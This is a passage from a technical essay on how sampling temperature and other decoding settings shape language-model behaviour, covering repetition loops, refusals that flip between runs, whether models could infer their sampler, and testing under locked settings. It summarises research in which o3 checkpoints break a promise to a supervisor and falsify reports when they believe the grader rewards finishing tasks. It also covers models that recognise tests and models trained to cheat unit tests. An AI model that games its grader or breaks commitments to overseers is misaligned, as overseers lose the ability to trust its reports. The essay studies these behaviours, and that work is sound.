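Pipis and colleagues found patterns resembling both mechanisms in two AIME solutions by OpenThinker3 1.5B. In one, the model kept restating that each two-letter word has its letters in alphabetical order, which is true but didn't help solve the problem. In the other, it made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. These examples don't show how much each mechanism contributes to looping in real models, where the possible steps are hard to list and several causes can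 act at once.

Once a loop has started, each repetition also makes the next more likely. In both AIME solutions, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued. Holtzman and colleagues had seen the same effect in GPT-2, even with phrases made of random words. If each token of a repeated 30-token sentence has a probability of 0.999, the model will complete another copy 97 percent of the time even at T = 1.

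A very small share of the training data can produce this feedback. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training walks with a walk that looped between the start and the hub, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. In the version of the puzzle where the choice at the hub was hard, this change raised the average number of returns at T = 0.2 from 6 to 34. Web text contains some highly repetitive pages, so ordinary pretraining could produce the same feedback.

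Repetitive text can make a stronger model loop too. Pipis and colleagues cut off the divisibility solution at the first contradiction and had QwQ-32B continue it under greedy decoding. The model corrected the mistake in all five attempts. When they cut off the same solution much later, after OpenThinker3 had repeated itself many times, QwQ-32B got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts. Both tests used the same weights and decoder, so the difference came from the text.

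### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

How much temperature helps depends on the size of the underlying error. When the model's probabilities were only slightly wrong, sampling at T = 1 let it reach the goal in about 99 percent of puzzles, with walks as long as the teacher's.

Raising the temperature helped only partly when the right step was hard to identify. It reduced repetition but did not teach the model which path to take. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model at T = 1 reached the goal in 72 percent of puzzles, whereas the teacher almost always did. The model's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect student.

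The alphabetical-order problem shows a similar gap. Pipis and colleagues cut off OpenThinker3's solution just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher. GPT-5 then judged whether each continuation contained an insight that would help solve the problem. At T = 0.7, it counted 1 such continuation from the student and 34 from the teacher. At T = 1, it counted 8 from the student and 32 from the teacher. The higher temperature helped the student, but it still produced far fewer useful continuations than the teacher, which had learned the problem better.

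Changing the decoder in other ways has the same limitation. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested a decoding rule meant to prevent word-for-word loops. It roughly halved the rate of loops in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters without lowering their scores on standard tests. But a model can loop without repeating itself exactly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits to a network that suppress exact repetition. On difficult factual questions, its larger models often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of tokens. One model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode and wrote, "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". It had described the loop correctly, but it kept looping.

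Some developers try to remove loops during training instead. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage that finds the token where each loop in the model's own output began. It then trains the model to prefer other tokens that were plausible under its own predictions at that point. The developers applied this stage to all six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

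Others advise users not to lower the temperature. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0, for which it says the model's reasoning is optimised, and warns that lower temperatures may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. This could mean that training fitted the logits to the default temperature, as in the earlier derivation, but the risk of loops would justify the same advice for a model trained at any temperature.

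### Refusals that change between runs

A model's decision to refuse a harmful request can also vary with sampling. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that determine the decoder's random choices), producing 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counted as flipping at a given temperature if the five responses did not all get the same label.

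| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The flips at T = 0.3 probably don't come from cases like the 5 percent token. If a single two-way choice decided whether the model complied, and compliance had a 5 percent chance at T = 1, the request would flip in only about one in 3,700 sets of five responses at T = 0.3. Many of these requests must have been closer to the borderline, or had several points at which the answer could change direction. Larsen didn't record token probabilities, so we can't tell which.

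Stability also varied with the type of request. In a separate analysis of Llama, 89 percent of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Models may have had clearer training on self-harm than on how much of a copyrighted text they can quote.

More flips don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0 percent, at T = 1, and suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help with the request. The average also need not rise because, in a two-way choice, a higher temperature moves both probabilities towards one half. Compliance becomes more common where it was rare, but this can be offset by a decrease where it was the usual response.

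Many flips involved only partial compliance. Across all 20 responses to each request, an average of 24.9 percent of requests flipped. The average falls to 11.4 percent if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8 percent if it counts as compliance.

The flips at T = 0 need another explanation, because greedy decoding makes no random choices. Small numerical differences on the server are one cause. Llama gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73 percent of requests, but Qwen2.5 did so for only 18 percent. The judge is another cause, since it sampled at its default temperature of 1 and could label identical responses differently. It did so for 1 of the 643 requests where Llama's five responses were identical and 9 of the 154 where Qwen2.5's were. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen2.5's other requests, it would have caused about 51 flips at T = 0, more than half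 of the 81 that Larsen counted. The Llama results are better evidence that temperature makes refusals less stable, because judge noise can explain very little of their rise from 5.1 to 23.6 percent.

The choice of judge also affects the totals. Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled the responses of two of the models, agreed with Claude on 89 percent of them. Counting only the responses on which both judges agreed reduced those models' flip rate across all 20 settings from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, because judges also disagree on responses that really do fall between refusal and compliance. Larsen had no human labels to show how much of the drop was judge error.

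For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single response had the same label as the majority when the test was run five times. The labels matched 98.7 percent of the time at T = 0, 95.1 percent at T = 0.3, 92.8 percent at T = 0.7 and 90.3 percent at T = 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response was one of the five that determined the majority. High agreement at T = 0 also shows only that greedy decoding is consistent. Repeated greedy tests could agree perfectly and still all miss a behaviour that has a 5 percent chance of appearing under sampling.

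All four models are small by 2026 standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are more stable. The requests were also plain, with no attempt to disguise them or argue the model out of refusing.

Safety training can take decoding into account. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, found that the safety training of older open models could fail under decoding settings it had not covered, and that training across a range of settings reduced the problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied a similar approach to unlearning. In each round of training, they sampled several answers to every question and added the most revealing ones to the material the model had to forget. On the questions about invented authors, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 samples.

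## Could a model change its behaviour because it has inferred its sampler?

Loops and refusals can vary with temperature even in a model that has no information about its decoder. It is a stronger claim that a model could work out how the decoder is choosing its tokens and behave differently for that reason. Three conditions would have to hold:

1. The text contains a usable signal of the setting.
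2. Training has given the model an incentive to respond differently to that signal.
3. Enough text comes before the decision for the signal to be clear.

The third condition rules out an inferred temperature as the cause of a refusal in the first sentence, but not as the cause of a decision made after a few thousand tokens of reasoning.

### When would knowing the temperature pay?

If a developer samples every training answer at T = 1, a model that estimated its temperature would reach the same estimate every time, so using the estimate could never earn more reward than ignoring it. The same is true of a constant top-p or number of attempts.

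Even a model trained at a single temperature can learn a reaction that later looks as if it has inferred its sampler. At T = 1, sampling sometimes produces a poor token, and a model that rechecks its work after an odd step gets more reward than one that carries on. If someone later runs this model at T = 1.3, odd steps become more common and it rechecks more often. It would react the same way to a mistake typed by a user, so the extra rechecking doesn't show that it has inferred the temperature.

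Training with mixed sampling settings can give a model an incentive to infer its sampler, and the earlier two-option example shows how large that incentive might be. The target was to choose the better option 90 percent of the time, which takes a logit gap of 1.32 at T = 0.6 and 3.30 at T = 1.5. Suppose training uses both temperatures equally often and scores the model by reward minus the divergence penalty. A model that can adjust its gap to the temperature scores 0.733. A model that can't must use one gap for both. The best single gap is about 2.45, which gives the better option 98 percent of the time at T = 0.6 and 84 percent at T = 1.5, for an average score of 0.715. Inferring the temperature would therefore raise the score by about 2 percent. If the temperatures range only from 1.0 to 1.4, the gain is about 0.2 percent.

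In recipes without the penalty, the incentive can disappear, because a very wide gap makes rewarded answers almost certain at any temperature. Knowing the temperature would still help a model if caution reduced its reward. For instance, if the developer penalised long answers, a model would do best to recheck its work often at high temperatures and rarely at low ones.

### Cut-offs and selection

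A cut-off such as top-p leaves a signal because unlikely tokens never appear. If the cut-off removes 3 percent of the probability at a typical position, about 100 tokens with no excluded token among them favour the cut-off by 20 to 1. In a chat answer where it removes only 0.1 percent, this takes about 3,000 tokens. If the model had an accurate record of its own probabilities, the appearance of a single excluded token would prove that no such cut-off was in use. But a low temperature also makes unlikely tokens rare, so their absence alone can't distinguish a cut-off from a low temperature.

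A model gains little from detecting a cut-off. Suppressing unlikely tokens helps when there is no cut-off and usually does no harm when there is one, so the same behaviour works in both cases. An exception is a request for a rare outcome, such as a coin that lands on one side 5 percent of the time. With p = 0.9, a model that gives that side a probability of 5 percent will never produce it. If the model raises the probability enough to survive the cut, the side will appear more than 10 percent of the time. Even a model that knew the setting couldn't produce a 5 percent outcome with one token, and would have to build it from several less lopsided choices.

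Selection, by contrast, can create a large incentive to adapt, but a model can't tell from a single answer whether selection is being used. In the earlier example with two plausible answers, A and B, suppose that half the training questions allow one attempt and half allow two attempts with a perfect checker. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of question does best by always answering A when it has one attempt and answering A 60 percent of the time when it has two. It succeeds on 68 percent of all questions. A model that can't distinguish them does best by answering A 70 percent of the time on every question, and succeeds on 64.5 percent.

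To gain those 3.5 percentage points, the model would need a cue, such as a statement in the prompt or the type of question. If a developer trained for eight attempts on programming and one attempt on everything else, the model could learn to vary its programs more than its prose. This habit would be tied to programming and wouldn't require any information about selection.

### Training at several temperatures

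Some developers mix temperatures in training. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4. The researchers wanted to avoid a compute-intensive search for the best temperature, which can change during training. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), which later used the method as a comparison, specifies that each answer keeps the same temperature from the first token to the last. Evidence about the temperature can therefore build up over the answer.

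Evidence that distinguishes temperatures between 1 and 1.4 builds up slowly. If the true temperature is 1.4, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 provides, on average, only 0.024 nats of evidence for T = 1.4 over T = 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 120 such choices, or 1,200 tokens if one token in ten involves such a choice. The answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. Telling 1.1 from 1.0 at the same odds would take about 1,500 choices. Very unlikely tokens would add some evidence that this calculation leaves out, but a model would often finish an answer before it could identify the temperature, and knowing it would have helped the model very little.

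The mixture did about as well as the best single temperature early in training and overtook it at step 95. Zhuang and colleagues then tried more extreme combinations. Training at a single temperature above about 1.4 didn't work well, but a mixture of 1.0 and four temperatures from 1.8 to 2.1 matched the best single setting, which scored about 0.56. With four temperatures from 2.8 to 3.1, the score was 0.51.

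Of existing work, the extreme mixtures come closest to meeting all three conditions. Text sampled at T = 3 becomes garbled within a few tokens, so the signal is strong and early. A model that responded by tripling the gaps between its logits might still finish with the right answer and earn the reward. But the scores don't show that this happened, because a model that learned nothing useful from the garbled answers could have reached the same scores. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the samples at T = 1.0 anchored the learning.

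They measured accuracy, success within many attempts, entropy and answer length. They didn't compare the model's predictions after low-temperature and high-temperature text, or reward different behaviour at different temperatures. They also ran the accuracy tests on base models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, below every temperature used in training. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether a model had learned to tell 1.0 from 1.4.

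Another of their methods changes the temperature within an answer, raising it only where the model's entropy is high. The network's own predictions largely determine the next token's temperature, so it doesn't need to infer the temperature from earlier text. It doesn't need to represent the temperature either, because it can learn larger logit gaps at uncertain positions. Compared with training at T = 1.0, this method raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.0 to 23.5 percent but lowered the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 51.7 to 40.5 percent. Larger gaps would make answers less varied at an ordinary fixed temperature, but they are a doubtful explanation for this drop, because training at T = 1.2 throughout should also have widened the gaps, and that model solved 53.3 percent.

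*TGRL* (2026) groups training answers by temperature, and its training program estimates whether a higher temperature helps on each prompt. The researchers checked this estimate on a task with four-bit prompts and two-token answers, which is small enough to calculate the exact chance of success at any temperature. Only the training program uses the estimate, and the model doesn't receive it. With a longer version of such a task, researchers could calculate exactly how much a model would gain by inferring its temperature, which nobody can do for real mathematics problems.

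### Three experiments that could settle it

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model changes its behaviour because it has inferred its sampler. Three experimental designs could distinguish such a change from the passive effects of decoding.

Researchers could swap the text by having a model write one passage at a low temperature and another at a high one, then continue each passage at both temperatures. The table shows the chance that each of three kinds of model would choose the better of two options after the passage, if it had been trained at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.5 to do so 90 percent of the time.

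| Model | 0.6 text, run at 0.6 | 1.5 text, run at 0.6 | 0.6 text, run at 1.5 | 1.5 text, run at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the passage | 98% | 98% | 84% | 84% |
| Grows more confident after predictable text | 99% | 98% | 86% | 81% |
| Compensates for the temperature it infers | 90% | 99.6% | 71% | 90% |

The second row uses assumed gaps of 2.7 after the low-temperature passage and 2.2 after the high-temperature one. The base model that G. and Lindsey studied belongs in this row because its entropy fell as it continued low-temperature text.

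A model that infers its temperature from the preceding text and compensates for it can be identified by its errors. It becomes too confident when high-temperature text precedes a low-temperature run, because it infers the wrong temperature. If the behaviour depended only on the current run's temperature, the decoder would be enough to explain it.

Even the pattern in the third row would need a further check. The researchers could replace the high-temperature passage with equally surprising text from another author. If the model reacted the same way, it would have learned to be careful after odd text, whatever the cause. If it reacted only to the high-temperature passage, that would be good evidence that it had inferred something about its sampler.

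An experimenter could tell the model, truly or falsely, that its temperature is high or low while keeping the real setting fixed. A model that followed the statement even when it was false would be acting on a belief about its sampler, though not one it had inferred. Models in the elephant experiments linked high temperature with strange writing, so a model told that its temperature is high might write more wildly through simple association, whereas a model that was compensating would write more cautiously.

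The most informative result would be a model that at first acts on a false statement about its sampler, then stops as its own text accumulates. To do this, it would have to compare the statement with what it had written. If the statement had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might treat the statement as false, be unable to adjust its behaviour in response, or have no incentive to do so.

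Developers could test whether a model can act on its sampling temperature by rewarding it for doing so. The model would write a neutral passage, then choose option A if the passage was sampled at a low temperature and B if it was sampled at a high one. Success on new prompts would show that a network can infer the temperature and act on it when trained to, but not that ordinary training produces this behaviour. Failure with long passages and widely separated temperatures would make it much less likely that ordinary training produces the behaviour by accident.

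In this design, the model should do no better than chance before it has written anything. If it does better, the set-up is leaking the temperature in some other way. Researchers could then test the trained model on passages sampled with a top-p cut-off or written by another author, to see whether it had learned about temperature in particular or only about surprising text. They should compare logits as well as choices.

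### Acting on beliefs about the grader

The closest existing evidence is about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its estimate of what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to fulfil the user's request behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user asked for.

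In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

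The researchers taught the beliefs through training because the model would probably have disbelieved them in a prompt, since many were false and odd, or it might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. False statements about temperature raise the same worries, so training the model on documents claiming that its developer always runs it at a high or a low temperature might work better than a line in the prompt.

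In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a programming task. The models were early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
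|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. That copy nearly stopped breaking its promise. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, setting the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. Across 14 programming tests, the influence of the grader's preference grew during reinforcement learning while the relative influence of the other three changed little, so the late model hadn't simply become more responsive to all authorities.

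They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. It usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four tests it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two further models to cheat on unit tests. Their average shift towards the grader's preferred style was larger than in the original models, at 86 percentage points compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b and 15 compared with 2 for Kimi K2.5.

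The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run. LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the growth on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find it. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the set-up may have been poor. Højmark and colleagues warn that a poor set-up could cause a null result on a new model, and they had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results.

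Evaluation awareness is a related phenomenon in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested and may change its behaviour. In hand-picked transcripts from the same paper, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another interpreted a stated grader preference as a trap. Evaluation awareness and reward-seeking both show that information about a model's circumstances can affect what it does as well as what it reports.

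### Why sampling may be different

These results show models acting on beliefs that researchers had given them, so none of the models had to infer anything from statistical traces in its own text. The documents also stated the grader's preferences in plain language, whereas a model has to estimate its temperature from many slightly unexpected tokens, which can have other causes.

The incentives differ even more. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that models reinforcement learning as competition between ways of thinking, suggests that attention to graders might spread because working out what the grader rewards can help with any task, while skill at one task may help only with similar ones. In the post's simulations, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to win, provided that reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and carries over between tasks at least as well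 as ordinary skills do. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic and doesn't test them on language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on real reinforcement learning runs. Its aim is to test arguments about these pressures with measurements, since most have so far been qualitative.

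Even if more varied tasks do encourage reward-seeking, they don't vary the decoding settings. A model trained on a thousand kinds of problem at T = 1 is graded on every kind but sampled at only one temperature. If tracking the sampler doesn't increase reward, adding tasks won't reinforce it. Where temperatures do vary, tracking the sampler has to compete with simpler habits that get nearly as much reward, such as making good answers very probable at every temperature.

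It is also less clear how a model would use this information. If it believes the grader rewards finished tasks, it can aim to finish them. To compensate for a temperature of 1.5, it would have to widen the gaps between its logits, which it can't do just by deciding to in its written reasoning. It could instead choose a strategy, such as checking each step twice or deriving a random choice from a long string. A capable model might do this without specific training, by combining what it has read about temperature with a value estimated from its own text or stated in the prompt.

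Sampling settings may also come to vary more often during training. Zhou and colleagues, whose system learns its own temperature, suggest learning other decoding decisions during training too. If developers combined that with long reasoning and a length penalty, a model would have evidence of its sampling settings, a reason to use that evidence and enough text to find it in.

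## What can tests show when decoding settings are fixed or hidden?

Larsen could compare refusals at four temperatures because anyone who runs an open model can choose its decoding settings. Outsiders can no longer do this with several leading commercial models, whose developers choose the settings and may not publish them.

### Who rejects the settings, and who ignores them

Anthropic withdrew the controls in steps. In October 2025, developers could set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but no longer both in one request. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens) to a non-default value, and returns a 400 error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends leaving out all three settings for the newest models too.

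OpenAI restricts its reasoning models in a similar way. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who asked GPT-5 nano for a temperature of 0.1 got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported." According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, developers can set temperature and top-p and request token probabilities only when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra appears to remove that option. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels of reasoning effort, none of which turns reasoning off, and according to LiteLLM, a library for calling many developers' models, OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that include a temperature.

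Some accounts say the settings are ignored rather than rejected. Both can be true because requests can reach the same model by different routes. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many developers, drops the three settings for Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that a direct request to OpenAI's reasoning models fails if it includes a temperature, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter. DeepSeek's own service accepts a temperature for its reasoning model but ignores it.

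For research, a silently dropped setting is worse than an error. Someone who requests T = 0 may publish results as "greedy" when the decoder sampled them at the default temperature. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 look for flaws in written requirements at five temperatures. Median accuracy stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, and repeated runs still varied at T = 0. Temperature may matter little for that task, but accuracy would also stay flat if the setting never reached the decoder.

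A simple check can show whether a service applies or ignores a request for T = 0. Suppose a model asked for a random number gives its most common answer 60 percent of the time at the default temperature. If the service ignores the request and uses the default, the chance of getting that answer twenty times in a row is about one in 27,000.

Any count of models without temperature control is approximate, because a model like GPT-5.4 can accept a temperature setting in one mode but not in another. Some services reject only certain values. Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), so testers can't request greedy decoding from it.

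### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Rounding can change which token greedy decoding picks. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

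Computing each logit involves sums of thousands of terms, which a graphics chip splits into parts and adds in parallel. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and may split the sums differently depending on the batch size. A user's logits can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. The company Thinking Machines Lab drew attention to this cause in 2025 and showed that adding in the same order at every batch size greatly reduces the variation.

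These tiny differences matter only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose one position in 1,000 has such a near-tie, and a second run picks the other token half the time. Two greedy answers will then differ in about 10 percent of cases after 200 tokens and 63 percent after 2,000. After the first difference, the rest of the answers can be very different. Anthropic's guide for Opus 5 notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models either.

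### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose measuring this leftover variation as if it came from a temperature. Let I stand for the serving conditions, such as batch size, hardware and numerical precision. T_n(I) is the temperature at which an ideal system with no rounding noise would vary as much as the real one does under conditions I with its temperature set to 0. The background temperature is the average over conditions:

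T_bg = E_I[T_n(I)]

No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta used a small open model in a stable set-up as a stand-in. Their estimate takes four steps:

1. Run the reference model at many temperatures from 0 to 1, collecting 32 answers of at most 32 tokens to each of 200 questions.
2. For each question and temperature, record what share of the answers match the most common one exactly.
3. Ask the tested model the same questions 100 times each at T = 0, and record the same shares.
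4. Find the reference temperature whose 200 shares are distributed most like the tested model's.

The test compares distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. For GPT-4.1 nano with SmolLM3-3B as the reference, the gap was 0.87 at T = 0, 0.12 at T = 0.05 and 0.63 at T = 0.15, so the estimated temperature is 0.05. Using Llama 3.2 3B as the reference gave an estimate of 0.10, and the average of the two is 0.075.

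| Model, set to T = 0 | SmolLM3 as reference | Llama as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are pilot figures for models that are now old. The two references differ by up to a factor of two because temperature changes some models' answers more than others'. The last three rows use only 30 questions. Claude Sonnet 4's zero means that its 30 short answers never varied. This is compatible with Anthropic's warning, because longer answers contain more chances for a near tie.

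Rounding error is also only loosely comparable to temperature. At T = 0.075, a decoder picks a token that trails the top token by 0.1 logits 21 percent of the time, and one that trails by 1 logit about once in 600,000 draws. Rounding also mostly affects near ties, but its errors are bounded, so a token that trails by more than that bound is never picked.

### How many answers does a rare behaviour take?

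As with pass@k, the chance of seeing a behaviour of rate r at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − r)^n

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − r)^n must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, n is about 3 / r.

| Rate | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | Answers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
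| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

If none of 100 answers shows a behaviour, the tester can rule out rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would show the behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

Without rounding noise, every greedy run is a copy of the first, so the formula applies with n = 1 even after 3,000 runs. Rounding noise hardly helps. Suppose it acts like a temperature of 0.075 and the behaviour depends on a two-way choice. If the behaviour has a 40 percent chance at T = 1, it turns up about once in 220 greedy runs. At 20 percent it turns up about once in 100 million runs, and the 5 percent token from the earlier example turns up about once in 10^17. Repeated greedy runs can therefore reveal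 only behaviours that would be obvious after a few ordinary samples.

Greedy runs are more useful when they cover many different prompts, because they can find behaviours that some prompts reliably trigger. Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't always substitute for testing more prompts. Suppose one prompt in twenty always triggers a behaviour and the others never do. The average rate is 5 percent, but ten prompts have only a 40 percent chance of revealing the behaviour, whether each is answered once or ten times. If every prompt instead triggers it 5 percent of the time, ten answers to each of ten prompts have a 99.4 percent chance of revealing it.

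Judge errors also limit what a test can measure. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, then 3,000 answers with a true rate of 0.1 percent will produce about 3 real cases and 30 false alarms, which someone has to read to tell apart. The judge may also be a model with locked settings. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* used Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 to grade sixteen models, and Opus 4.8, which no longer accepts that setting, to grade four others. Independent judges agreed with the grades on 89 to 94 percent of a 100-answer sample. That agreement is high enough for comparing average scores but far too low for measuring a rate of 0.1 percent.

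### What outsiders gain and lose

The argument for testing models at their default settings is that users typically get those settings. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used each model's defaults for this reason, but acknowledged that a provider may keep its defaults secret or change them without notice.

Testers could already choose the default settings when the settings were open, but locking them guarantees that other customers use the defaults too. When customers could run a model at T = 1.5, a test that found no problems at T = 1 didn't cover that use. Locking is therefore a real gain for safety testing, and ordinary users lose little.

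Tests can also give repeatable results on models that don't let users set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measured how many identical items a model could count before it usually got the total wrong. It repeated this measurement five times on each of nine such models, and the standard deviation for each model was between 0.7 and 6 percent.

Models are harder to compare fairly when their decoding settings differ. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history knowledge, ran Claude at a temperature of 0 but Gemini at 1, because lower temperatures reportedly make Gemini perform worse. GPT-5 models ran at their fixed default of 1. A small difference between Claude and GPT-5 could therefore come from the models, their decoding settings or chance, since each model answered each question only once per condition.

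When researchers can change the decoding settings, they can check whether a finding depends on them. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested Gemini 3 on physics questions at a temperature of 0.7, then repeated the tests at Google's recommended 1.0, with 30 attempts per question. The gap between the Flash and Pro models narrowed but remained, and the same three questions stayed hard. Google had retired the original Pro model before the repeat, so only the Flash comparison isolates the effect of temperature.

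Raising the temperature also helps testers find rare bad answers, even if they care only about behaviour at the default setting. If a two-way choice leads to a bad answer 0.1 percent of the time at T = 1, it does so 1 percent of the time at T = 1.5, and finding one takes about 300 answers instead of 3,000. Token probabilities would be even better, since they can show the 0.1 percent directly when the choice is made at a known token. Outsiders can use neither method when the temperature is fixed and the token probabilities are hidden.

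When decoding settings are fixed or hidden, outside tests can show almost nothing about whether a model has information about its sampler. Asking a model locked at T = 1 for its temperature proves nothing, because a model that has memorised the usual default is always right. The text-swap experiment needs passages that the same model wrote at two temperatures, which testers can't get from a locked model. Anthropic also rejects prefills on Opus 4.7 and later, so a tester can't place a passage at the start of the model's answer. Outsiders can still state a false temperature in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but they can't compare any change with the effect of really changing the temperature.

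Locking the decoding settings makes it easier to establish how a model behaves in ordinary use, but much harder to explain that behavior. Developers could keep most of the benefit by locking the settings for customers and giving researchers access to them.

### What to report

Readers can interpret a test only if they know how the tester obtained the answers. A report should state:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test, and whether requests went straight to the developer or through a gateway
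- the temperature, top-p and top-k requested, and whether the service applied, rejected or ignored them. "Default" is an acceptable entry if the report also gives the published value or says that there is none
- the reasoning effort and the length limit, which can determine whether a service accepts the other settings
- the number of prompts and the number of answers to each, as separate figures
- how many answers showed the behaviour, and if none did, the highest rate that the test can't rule out, which is about 3 divided by the number of independent answers
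- any selection among answers, including retries after an error or a refusal
- for results at T = 0, how often repeated runs gave identical text
- the judge, its settings, and how often it flagged answers that a person found harmless
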